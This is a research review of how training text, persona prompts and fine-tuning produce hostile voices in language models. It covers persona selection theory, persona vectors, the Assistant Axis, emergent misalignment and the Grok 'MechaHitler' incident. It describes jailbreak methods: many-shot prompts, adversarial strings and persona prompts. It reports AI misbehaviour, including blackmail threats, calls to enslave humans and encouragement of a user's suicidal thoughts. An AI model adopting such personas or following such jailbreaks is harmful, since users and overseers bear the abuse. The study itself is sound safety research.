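They compared two corpora. In one, authors A and B nearly always used the true meaning of all four operators, and C nearly always used the false one. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful about two operators, with little overlap, so there was no group of generally truthful authors. Both corpora also had four authors, D to G, who ranged from mostly untruthful to mostly truthful but used only three of the operators. They tested how the model would complete equations by D to G that used the fourth operator.

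When the corpus included a truthful group, the model gave true answers for G, the most truthful of the four, and false answers for D, the least truthful. Without that group, it showed no clear pattern and gave false answers for G. The author whose record most resembled G's had used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

Both corpora contained true equations for every operator, so the difference came from which habits the same authors had together. Hostility may work similarly. If the people who use a certain slang are hostile about every subject, the slang could draw out hostility even on subjects the model has never seen them write about. If they are hostile about only one subject, it might not. Counting toxic documents would not distinguish these two corpora. However, Joshi and colleagues did not test hostility, and their models were given the author's identity as a label, whereas a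 real model has to infer it from the writing.

Probes of these small models recovered both the true and the false answer, whichever kind of author the equation named. Their accuracy was 92 to 100 percent for the true answer, 79 to 96 percent for the false one, and less than 50 percent for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model therefore seems to compute both answers and then select one. If large models do the same, post-training could change which answer they select, but a different prompt could still elicit the unwanted one.

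### Simulators and characters

In 2022, a writer using the name Janus described models such as GPT-3 as simulators, which can produce many characters without being any of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this idea to chatbots. They call the characters "simulacra". The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that picks each next token.

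Shanahan and colleagues explain the difference between a simulator and an actor with the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that a chatbot's character is likewise not fixed, because many characters fit the text at each point in a conversation, and each new sentence rules some out.

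The characters come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in the training text. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and claimed to be in love with another. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such behaviour to familiar stories, like those about rejected lovers or machines that attack people to protect themselves. In their view, an abusive reply shows that the training text included abusive people and that the conversation made such a character likely. They reject the idea that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, exposes the model's real nature.

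They propose a way to describe chatbots but do not test how chatbots work. They take no position on whether a network represents its characters internally.

### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues extended the account to chatbots, crediting Andreas, Janus and others for the underlying idea. In their persona selection model, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They claim that post-training then refines one of these, the assistant persona, and that users mostly interact with it.

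They also describe their account in terms of probability. Pre-training leaves the language model with several hypotheses about what the assistant is like, including that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples act as evidence for or against each hypothesis. The result is still a distribution over possible assistants, so a prompt can shift it. Marks and his co-authors use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Those examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

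To predict the effect of training on an input x and an output y, one asks what sort of character would answer x with y. The training should make the assistant more like that character. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in other contexts. To predict how a finished chatbot will behave, one asks what the assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

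Marks and his co-authors are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the assistant persona explains. Post-training can teach new abilities, and they expect that much more of it could produce goals that belong to no persona. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they had the impression, based on intuition rather than measurement, that the persona selection model had not become less accurate.

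### Objections to the persona selection model

Some adversarial prompts are strings of nearly meaningless text that a computer search has found to make a model comply. These strings don't suggest any obvious character. Marks and his co-authors respond that such a string exploits a fault in the network, much as getting an author drunk might change what a character does. The search looks for strings that make the model's reply open with words such as "Sure, here's", after which the most likely continuation is compliant. This explains why the model keeps complying after the opening, but not why the string produces the opening. Filtering hostile speakers out of a corpus might do little against such attacks.

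Chatbots also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Marks and his co-authors attribute these mistakes to the model's limited ability. Similarly, a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will give that mistake even to a chemist who is meant to be an expert. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any strange behaviour to poor simulation.

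A more fundamental objection is that the network may have goals of its own. A popular drawing illustrates this idea by showing the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the network runs the assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. Between these views, the network might contain a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for example to keep users engaged, even if no persona has that aim.

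Marks and his co-authors give two reasons to expect most goal-directed behaviour to come from personas. The first is that post-training may mainly draw out abilities the base model already has. The second is that pre-training has already taught the network to simulate people with goals, so reusing that ability is an easy way to fit the post-training examples.

Their tests show that post-training changes more than the assistant's lines. In one, a user's message stated that a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with the result that led to the puzzle 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. In another test, the chat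 model received the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in it, and always changed the subject.

These results could mean that the assistant's traits spread to other speakers, or that the network has acquired preferences of its own. Either way, a prompt that replaces the assistant with another speaker may leave some of the protections from post-training in place. *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask*, an essay that applies the persona selection model to three alignment techniques, notes that each technique's effect depends on how much of the model's behaviour the persona explains.

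In the comments on Marks and colleagues' post, one critic argued that the theory can explain any result after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed friendly after training on such code. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training. The critic's request for advance predictions is still reasonable, and experiments that change the corpus are one way to meet it.

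Another commenter expected that heavy training on long tasks would distort the assistant until it resembled no one in the pre-training text. The choice of pre-training text would then influence the finished model less.

### What filtering should do if the mixture account is right

Filtering could change how much weight the model gives the hostile speaker, how well it imitates that speaker, or how well it distinguishes that speaker from others. These changes lead to different predictions.

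If filtering lowers only the weight the model gives to hostile speakers, toxic output after neutral prompts should fall roughly in proportion to the amount of hostile text removed. A slightly longer hostile prompt should still bring back abuse as fluent as before filtering. An experiment that used only neutral prompts would make the filter look much more effective than it is.

If the imitation also gets worse, even a long hostile prompt should produce milder or less convincing abuse. The closest support comes from Andreas, who expects models to infer less about authors in languages with little training text. But heavy filtering may still leave a lot of hostile text in a large corpus. A corpus the size of Minder and colleagues' might hold 1.5 million hateful documents, and a filter that removed nine-tenths of them would leave 150,000. Dangerous knowledge may be easier to remove than hostility,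 because a model can assemble an insult from common words but may be unable to work out a missing technical step.

If the model becomes worse at telling hostile speakers from others, it would be harder to provoke, because a hostile prompt would have less effect on the weights it gives to different speakers. But post-training relies on the same distinction, so a model that can't separate hostile speakers from merely blunt ones may learn to avoid both or continue to imitate both. It would also be more likely to miss veiled hostility in a user's message. In an experiment, the model would be worse at identifying toxicity, and post-training would reduce its toxic output by less than it does in a model trained on unfiltered text.

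## Tests of finished models given a persona or a tone

Researchers can test whether a finished chatbot will still write in a hostile voice by giving it a persona or a tone and comparing the output with its default output. In 2023, a persona description of a few words was enough to make ChatGPT consistently abusive. In some later models this effect has almost disappeared, while in others a hostile persona still makes the toxicity score several times higher.

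### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered to developers as ChatGPT in March 2023. They put each persona in the system message, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. Of their 90 personas, 69 were real people such as politicians, dictators and journalists, 12 were common names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person".

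Under each persona, ChatGPT commented on more than 120 subjects, including religions, countries and professions, and completed 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The team scored about half a million outputs with Perspective. For the comments, they sampled five replies per persona and subject and kept the highest score. They also measured the response rate, or how often ChatGPT answered instead of declining when openly asked for something toxic.

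| Persona | Toxicity of comments | Response rate | Toxicity of completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
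| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

With the persona "a bad person", the toxicity score rose from 0.11 to 0.62 and the response rate from 0.13 to 0.97. Keeping only the highest of five toxicity scores exaggerates how toxic a typical reply was, both with and without a persona, so the comparison is still valid.

Giving ChatGPT the persona "a normal person" nearly tripled its response rate but barely changed its toxicity score. Nothing in that description suggested malice, so ChatGPT's refusals seem to have depended partly on the assistant persona.

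Real people's names strongly affected the comments but had little effect on the completed sentences, where even dictators scored only 0.16. The comments in the table mostly answered requests for something negative, which invite harsh replies from a harsh character. With a neutral request, the average score across personas was 0.17, although more than 8 percent of the replies scored above 0.5.

Toxicity also differed between personas of the same profession, with Nelson Mandela's scoring 0.13 and Richard Nixon's 0.35. Deshpande and colleagues asked an earlier OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and the answers correlated with toxicity at 0.7. A persona's toxicity followed the person's reputation, which a model learns largely from what other people have written. A calm, accurate biography of a tyrant may therefore help a model write hostile text when prompted to speak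 as that tyrant, and a toxicity filter would leave the biography in the corpus.

The experiment did not separate persona from register, because the system message also told ChatGPT to copy the person's writing style and vocabulary. Giving it the persona of the boxer Muhammad Ali roughly tripled its toxicity score from Perspective. A sample reply insults the members of one profession as fools and clowns, but it also uses "ain't" repeatedly. Perspective too often flags African-American English as toxic, so part of the increase may come from the imitated dialect.

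### Replications on later models

Most recent models produce little toxic text by default, and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found no substantial difference between open and proprietary models. But ChatGPT also had a low default toxicity score in 2023, so a low default score does not predict how a model will behave under a hostile persona.

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the 2023 experiment. They translated its personas and system message into Chinese, dropped personas that did not suit a Chinese setting, and had four Chinese models comment on 240 social groups. Each model wrote about 369,000 responses. For every combination of group and request, the team divided the Perspective score with a persona by the score without one, then took the median of these ratios.

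For Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, the ratio typically stayed between 1 and 1.3 even for strongly negative personas. It reached 9.4 for Qwen as "a hateful person" and passed 10 for DeepSeek as "a nasty person". For Ernie, "a dreadful person" gave a ratio above 40, but Ernie's default score was close to zero, so a rise from 0.005 to 0.2 would be enough to give a ratio of 40.

The size of the increase is a better guide. Averaged over all the bare descriptions, good and bad, a persona raised the score by about 0.075 in Hunyuan, 0.145 in Qwen and just over 0.2 in Ernie. The matching figure for ChatGPT in 2023 is about 0.4, assuming that all seven negative descriptions scored near 0.63. So the effect in these three Chinese models is between a fifth and a half of the effect in ChatGPT. DeepSeek differs less from ChatGPT, as its score rose by nearly 0.4 under the personas of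 ancient dictators.

Some of this shrinkage may come from the method. Liu and colleagues averaged over friendly requests as well as hostile ones, took the highest of three scores rather than the highest of five, and scored Chinese text with a tool first built for English. Each of these choices could make the increase look smaller.

The effect of personas on refusals varied by model. Qwen and Ernie refused less often under any bare description, even "a good person", while DeepSeek refused more often. Hunyuan refused more often under negative descriptions and less often under the others. This is consistent with safety training that taught it to treat a malicious persona as a warning.

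Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, varied single traits instead of whole characters. They gave each language model a description of a person who scores high or low on one of the six traits in HEXACO, a psychological model of personality. Varying agreeableness changed toxicity the most. The table gives average Perspective scores, multiplied by 100, on 1,199 especially difficult openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

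| Model | Default | Low agreeableness | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.2 | 33.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.2 | 31.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.1 | 36.7 | 10.6 |

The disagreeable persona raised GPT-4o-mini's score much more on the difficult openings, from 13.2 to 33.0, than on a second set not designed to provoke toxic text, where the score rose only from 2.6 to 4.5. This is roughly what the mixture account would predict. On the easier set, the same persona raised Llama's score from 3.1 to 15.3, so how much the effect depends on difficult openings varies by model.

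When given a persona with a low score on honesty and humility, all three models were less toxic than their defaults on the difficult openings and started to flatter people. Perspective detects rudeness, and insincere flattery is not rude, so a toxicity score can improve even as the persona becomes less sincere.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a persona weakens refusals. Seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were assigned eight fictional characters and given XSTest's safe and unsafe questions. At the start of a conversation, the models in character complied with more unsafe requests and refused more safe ones than they did without a persona. The gap was smaller in larger models but persisted in Gemini, and it closed over about 100 rounds of conversation as the models drifted back to their default behaviour.

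The extra compliance appeared in every category of unsafe request except discrimination, the category closest to toxic text. Some of it was harmless. When asked about shooting a politician, one small model playing the bumbling office manager Michael Scott gave advice on exposing politicians who are out of touch. An evaluator that only checks for refusals would count this answer as a safety failure.

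### Villains and ordinary people

A model may agree to play a villain and still play the part badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 model versions on 800 fictional characters, split equally among heroes, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another language model graded each performance, starting from 5 points and deducting for every action or line that did not fit the character. Scores averaged 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

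Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor imitation of villains to safety training, which teaches models to avoid deceit and selfishness. Another possible explanation is that pre-training text contains too few villains for models to learn to imitate them well. Only 2.6 percent of the characters in the full dataset were villains. But the largest drop in quality came between flawed but good characters and egoists, and egoists made up 27.5 percent of characters, more than heroes at 23.6 percent. If the dataset resembles the fiction in the models' pre-training text, rarity cannot explain that drop. Testing base models would better distinguish the two explanations, but the study covered only finished chatbots.

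The failed performances were often more openly hostile than the originals. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a queen tries to manipulate a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, which scored best on villains, kept the conflict polite. Perspective would probably rate Claude's version as more toxic, even though it imitated a villain less well. A toxicity score therefore can't measure how much of a malicious character a model has retained.

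Newer models can still take on malicious values when prompted to. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave low ratings to care and fairness on a questionnaire about moral values when they played eight toxic characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared which tasks a model preferred under 16 personas. Only the "evil" persona tended to reverse the default preferences, while the other 15 left much of them in place. A persona thus seems to need explicit malice to reverse the assistant's preferences.

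Models given mild personas also largely keep the assistant's charitable view of other people. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models the personas of ordinary people, matched to a human sample, and asked them to judge why a doctor had reported a colleague's fraud. Four Claude models released in 2026 rated the doctor as less intent on harming the colleague and more concerned for others than the human participants did.

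In a similar story with free-text answers, between 8.5 and 16.3 percent of people named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B named such a wish in at most 1 percent of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, that share rose to between 55 and 93 percent. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it was at most 7 percent. The model thus described malice readily when the text gave a reason for it, but rarely otherwise. This is only indirect evidence about hostile voices in the newest models, because attributing malice to someone else is different from speaking maliciously.

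### Changing only the tone

Tests that change the tone but not the speaker are harder to find than persona tests. Gehman and colleagues' experiment with CTRL, where a label selected the register, is still one of the cleaner examples. Later work mostly varies how hostile or emotional the prompt is.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that several open models matched the tone of their input. After toxic prompts, the probability of toxic output exceeded 98 percent for models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1, though it was lower for versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. After non-toxic prompts, it fell below 5 percent for some models. But a toxic prompt usually differs from a mild one in subject as well as tone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tone.

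*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the toxicity of 8,000 texts with and without added sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. The average rating fell by about 0.1 percent when people had written the additions and by 1.2 to 1.9 percent when a language model had written them. An emotional tone seems to barely affect how the model identifies toxicity, but the study didn't test whether it affects how much toxic text the model generates.

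Neither study varied dialect, historical period or literary form. A model asked for an insult in Victorian prose or in the style of a rap battle might well draw on different authors than it would for a plain insult. Persona tests vary style only by accident, as when ChatGPT imitated Muhammad Ali's speech. Perspective's known errors would also make it poorly suited to scoring such an experiment.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

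The best-known case of a tone instruction going wrong involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that replies publicly to users of the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with a supposed case of "anti-white hate", Grok named Adolf Hitler, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). In other posts, Grok linked people with Jewish surnames to extremism and called itself "MechaHitler".

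NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Musk said afterwards that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the offensive replies came without such provocation.

xAI had changed Grok's instructions at least twice in the preceding days. Around the July 4 weekend, it published a new system message telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The message also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were substantiated, as Fortune (2025) reported. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours.

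In its public statement, much of which Engadget reproduces, xAI blamed three of the old instructions. One described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI said it found these lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", where an ablation removes part of the instructions to see what changes. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values, and the one about tone made it match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

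This explanation fits the mixture account well. A thread full of extremist posts is already evidence for an extremist speaker, and an instruction to match its tone removes much of the effect of post-training that keeps the model in the assistant persona. None of the three lines names a hostile character, so if xAI is right, a change mainly in register caused the model to shift to a named persona.

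The case is still weak evidence about tone alone. The three lines asked for a matching register but also told Grok to be unafraid to offend, and the newly published instructions had encouraged similar behaviour. Grok's later behaviour doesn't isolate the cause either, because xAI removed the old instructions but also began to block hate speech before posting, and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9. xAI also had an interest in blaming a few lines of text, which are much easier to remove than a flaw in a trained model.

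KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the statement as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of the trigger, but an instruction to match extremist posts works only if the model can write them. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories can be rampant. Grok could plausibly have learned to write this way from those posts, but a web corpus also contains antisemitism from many other places, and the incident can't show which of these sources Grok learned from.

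A week later, the name reappeared when users asked Grok 4 for its surname. The model had searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and answered with that name, according to an explanation from xAI that the programmer Simon Willison quoted (Willison (2025)). Because the hostile text came from a search, filtering the pre-training corpus would not have kept it out.

### Tracing a voice to the corpus

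Persona tests show that a finished model can produce a hostile voice, but they can't show which training text it learned that voice from. The companies behind ChatGPT, Grok and most of the other models tested do not publish their corpora. DeepSeek and Hunyuan may have learned from different text, but they also differ in size, post-training and perhaps their developers' filters. Any of these differences could explain why a hostile persona multiplies one model's toxicity score tenfold and hardly changes the other's.

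Hunyuan's mild output doesn't show that its corpus lacked hostile speakers either. The model often refused, and a refusal doesn't show what it would otherwise have written. Gemma likewise almost never wrote anything malicious until the story included a grudge.

Post-training can even reverse a pattern that the corpus would lead one to expect, so inferring the corpus's contents from a finished model's scores can give the wrong answer. Deshpande and colleagues found that comments about Northern Europeans averaged 0.29 and comments about Africans 0.10, although online text tends to be more abusive about Africans. They suspect that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during preference training penalised some prejudices more heavily than others.

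The result also depends on how the researcher applies the persona. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used a small Llama model to compare system messages with steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations. One persona that looked safe under a system message became unsafe under steering in all eight areas of harm tested. The corpus was the same for both methods, so a ranking of personas by safety partly reflects the method used.

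To isolate the effect of the pre-training corpus, researchers need models that have the same design and post-training and differ only in their pre-training text. Testers who use a chatbot through a company's interface have no such models to compare.

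## Persona traits inside the network and after narrow fine-tuning

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can check whether its hostile traits arose during pre-training or later. In one open model, activation directions associated with malice and rudeness appeared within the first 0.25% of pre-training, and researchers could still use them to steer the finished chatbot. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers strengthens similar directions, and the model then gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Most of these studies used models whose pre-training corpus was already fixed, so they are better evidence of when the traits arise than of how a different corpus would change them.

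### Extracting a persona vector

For every token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding these vectors in finished chatbots. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

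To find a vector for "evil", they wrote five pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex. One description in each pair made Alex intent on causing suffering, and the other gave him a strong ethical compass. The model read a description and then continued a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A second language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and the team discarded any that fell short on either. The vector is the difference between two averages:

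v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the mean activation at one layer while the model wrote as the cruel Alex, and h̄₋ is the mean while it wrote as the kind Alex. Both versions face the same situations, so most of what the activations encode about details such as wallets and neighbours cancels out.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the vector at that layer while the model writes:

h ← h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

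The fraction v/‖v‖ is the vector scaled to length 1, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.1, steering moves each activation towards the trait by a tenth of that typical length, while a negative c moves it away. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added μ to the original formula because activations change greatly in size during pre-training, which would otherwise make early and late vectors hard to compare.

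Marks and colleagues point out that system messages, examples in a prompt and fine-tuning can all strengthen the same persona vectors. This suggests that a persona prompt and bad training data affect the model in similar ways. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a trait.

### When the vectors appear

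Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, of the base model OLMo-3-7B. The traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. At each checkpoint, the researchers used the vectors to steer the model in 20 new situations and measured how much the trait score rose.

Persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end. The team attributes this difference to malice being simple and common online, while jokes need skills the model is still acquiring. They did not test which documents produced either trait. The vectors may form earlier than the method can detect, because extraction works only once the model writes coherent text.

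A rough calculation suggests that, with such an early start, filtering would delay the evil vector but not prevent it. If 5.5 percent of the tokens were harmful, as in Minder and colleagues' corpus, the model would have trained on 660 million harmful tokens by the time it reached 12 billion tokens in total. With nine-tenths of the harmful text removed, it would reach the same amount after 120 billion tokens, or about 2 percent of pre-training. This assumes that the vector's emergence depends on the amount of harmful text and not on its share of the corpus.

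The earliest vectors were rough versions of those from the end of pre-training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between them (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Harm done for pleasure became more common in the evil continuations early in pre-training, although harm as a means to an end was the most common kind.

The evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of the two traits may be intertwined. If so, prompting the model only for a rude register could also make it more malicious, but the researchers did not test this.

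The evil vector also depends on the form of the text used to extract it. The team extracted three from the final base model, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, yet each vector raised the evil score on all three kinds of text. One of the nine increases was small enough to be due to chance. The model seems to have several partly separate directions for malice, so a filter that removed abusive dialogue might leave it with a direction learned from stories.

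### What post-training changes

Vectors from the early checkpoints could also steer the finished OLMo chatbot, and vectors from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. This is evidence that post-training keeps directions formed during pre-training.

OLMo's post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector's effect. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened after preference training, and the last stage made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since the polite example answers in supervised fine-tuning directly contradict rudeness, but only preference training provides a signal against harmful content.

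These results measure how easily a vector can push the model towards a trait, not how often the chatbot shows the trait without the vector. They fit the mixture account, in which post-training lowers the weight of hostile speakers but leaves the model able to imitate them.

The team repeated the experiment on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on a different mixture of text. The model already had persona vectors at its first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of pre-training. Vectors for rudeness and sycophancy from early checkpoints mostly still worked on the finished chatbot. However, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, out of about 15 trillion, had almost no effect on it. The evidence that an early evil vector still works after post-training therefore comes only from OLMo.

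### The Assistant Axis

A persona prompt usually changes many traits at once, not just the one that a persona vector isolates. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared whole characters by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, and the team recorded its average activations.

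In all three models, roles differed most along a dimension running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was 0.03 from the professional end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the nine dimensions with the next-largest differences, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average across the other roles.

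The axis seems to have meaning before post-training. The team took the axis from finished chatbots, added it to the activations of two base models and had the models continue sentences such as "My job is to". The continuations described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant persona may therefore draw on helpful professionals in the corpus, and filtering out much of their writing could weaken the persona. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

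They also tried 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when given the question alone. Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate, often without causing a refusal. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses before steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators after it.

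The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was not the only factor, because the demon persona led to more harmful answers than the angel persona even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

Some ordinary conversations also moved the models away from the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant persona during coding and writing help, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position.

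Messages that caused drift included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular authorial voice. For example, one user wanted a text to feel "rougher, more ironic", which changes the register without naming a hostile speaker. This request moved the model's activations away from the assistant persona, but the resulting text was not necessarily hostile.

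To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it. If the position is above the threshold τ, the formula changes nothing. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. The team set τ near the assistant's usual position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

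Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. The prompts had succeeded most of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third of them would still work after that reduction. In one uncapped conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, whereas with capping it recognised the user's distress. The experiments did not include frontier models or models trained to reason at length, and the simulated users may not behave like real ones.

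### Emergent misalignment

Training can cause a persona shift that persists without a persona prompt. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions then included calls to enslave humans.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

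A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests behaved badly only in a few narrow areas before fine-tuning. Afterward, it was broadly malicious, to a similar degree as the safety-trained model. This is evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning simply weakens the model's safety training.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. This is a second network that breaks activations down into millions of features, each active on only a small share of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, then steered GPT-4o with the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed malice in the fine-tuned models.

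Their explanation, which resembles the persona selection model, is that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona learned in pre-training, so the model also shows that persona's other behaviour.

The shift was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. About as many examples of good health advice, though unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5 percent. So few examples would probably not have restored the assistant persona if fine-tuning on insecure code had destroyed it.

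Training a model to use different vocabulary can have a similar effect, even without any bad advice. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states. According to the persona selection model, old bird names are evidence that the speaker lives in that period.

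Other evidence counts against a simple persona explanation. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one subject, such as medicine, and one task, such as tutoring. The misalignment spread readily to other subjects but less readily to other tasks. If the model had simply adopted a malicious persona, it should remain malicious when it switches from tutoring to summarising. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because a request to summarise a text leaves less room for harmful advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that the model shifts towards a malicious persona and that its representation of personas also breaks down.

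### The text that activates the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues searched WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2, for passages that strongly activated the toxic persona feature. Most were toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Jailbreak prompts with instructions to adopt a persona also strongly activated the feature.

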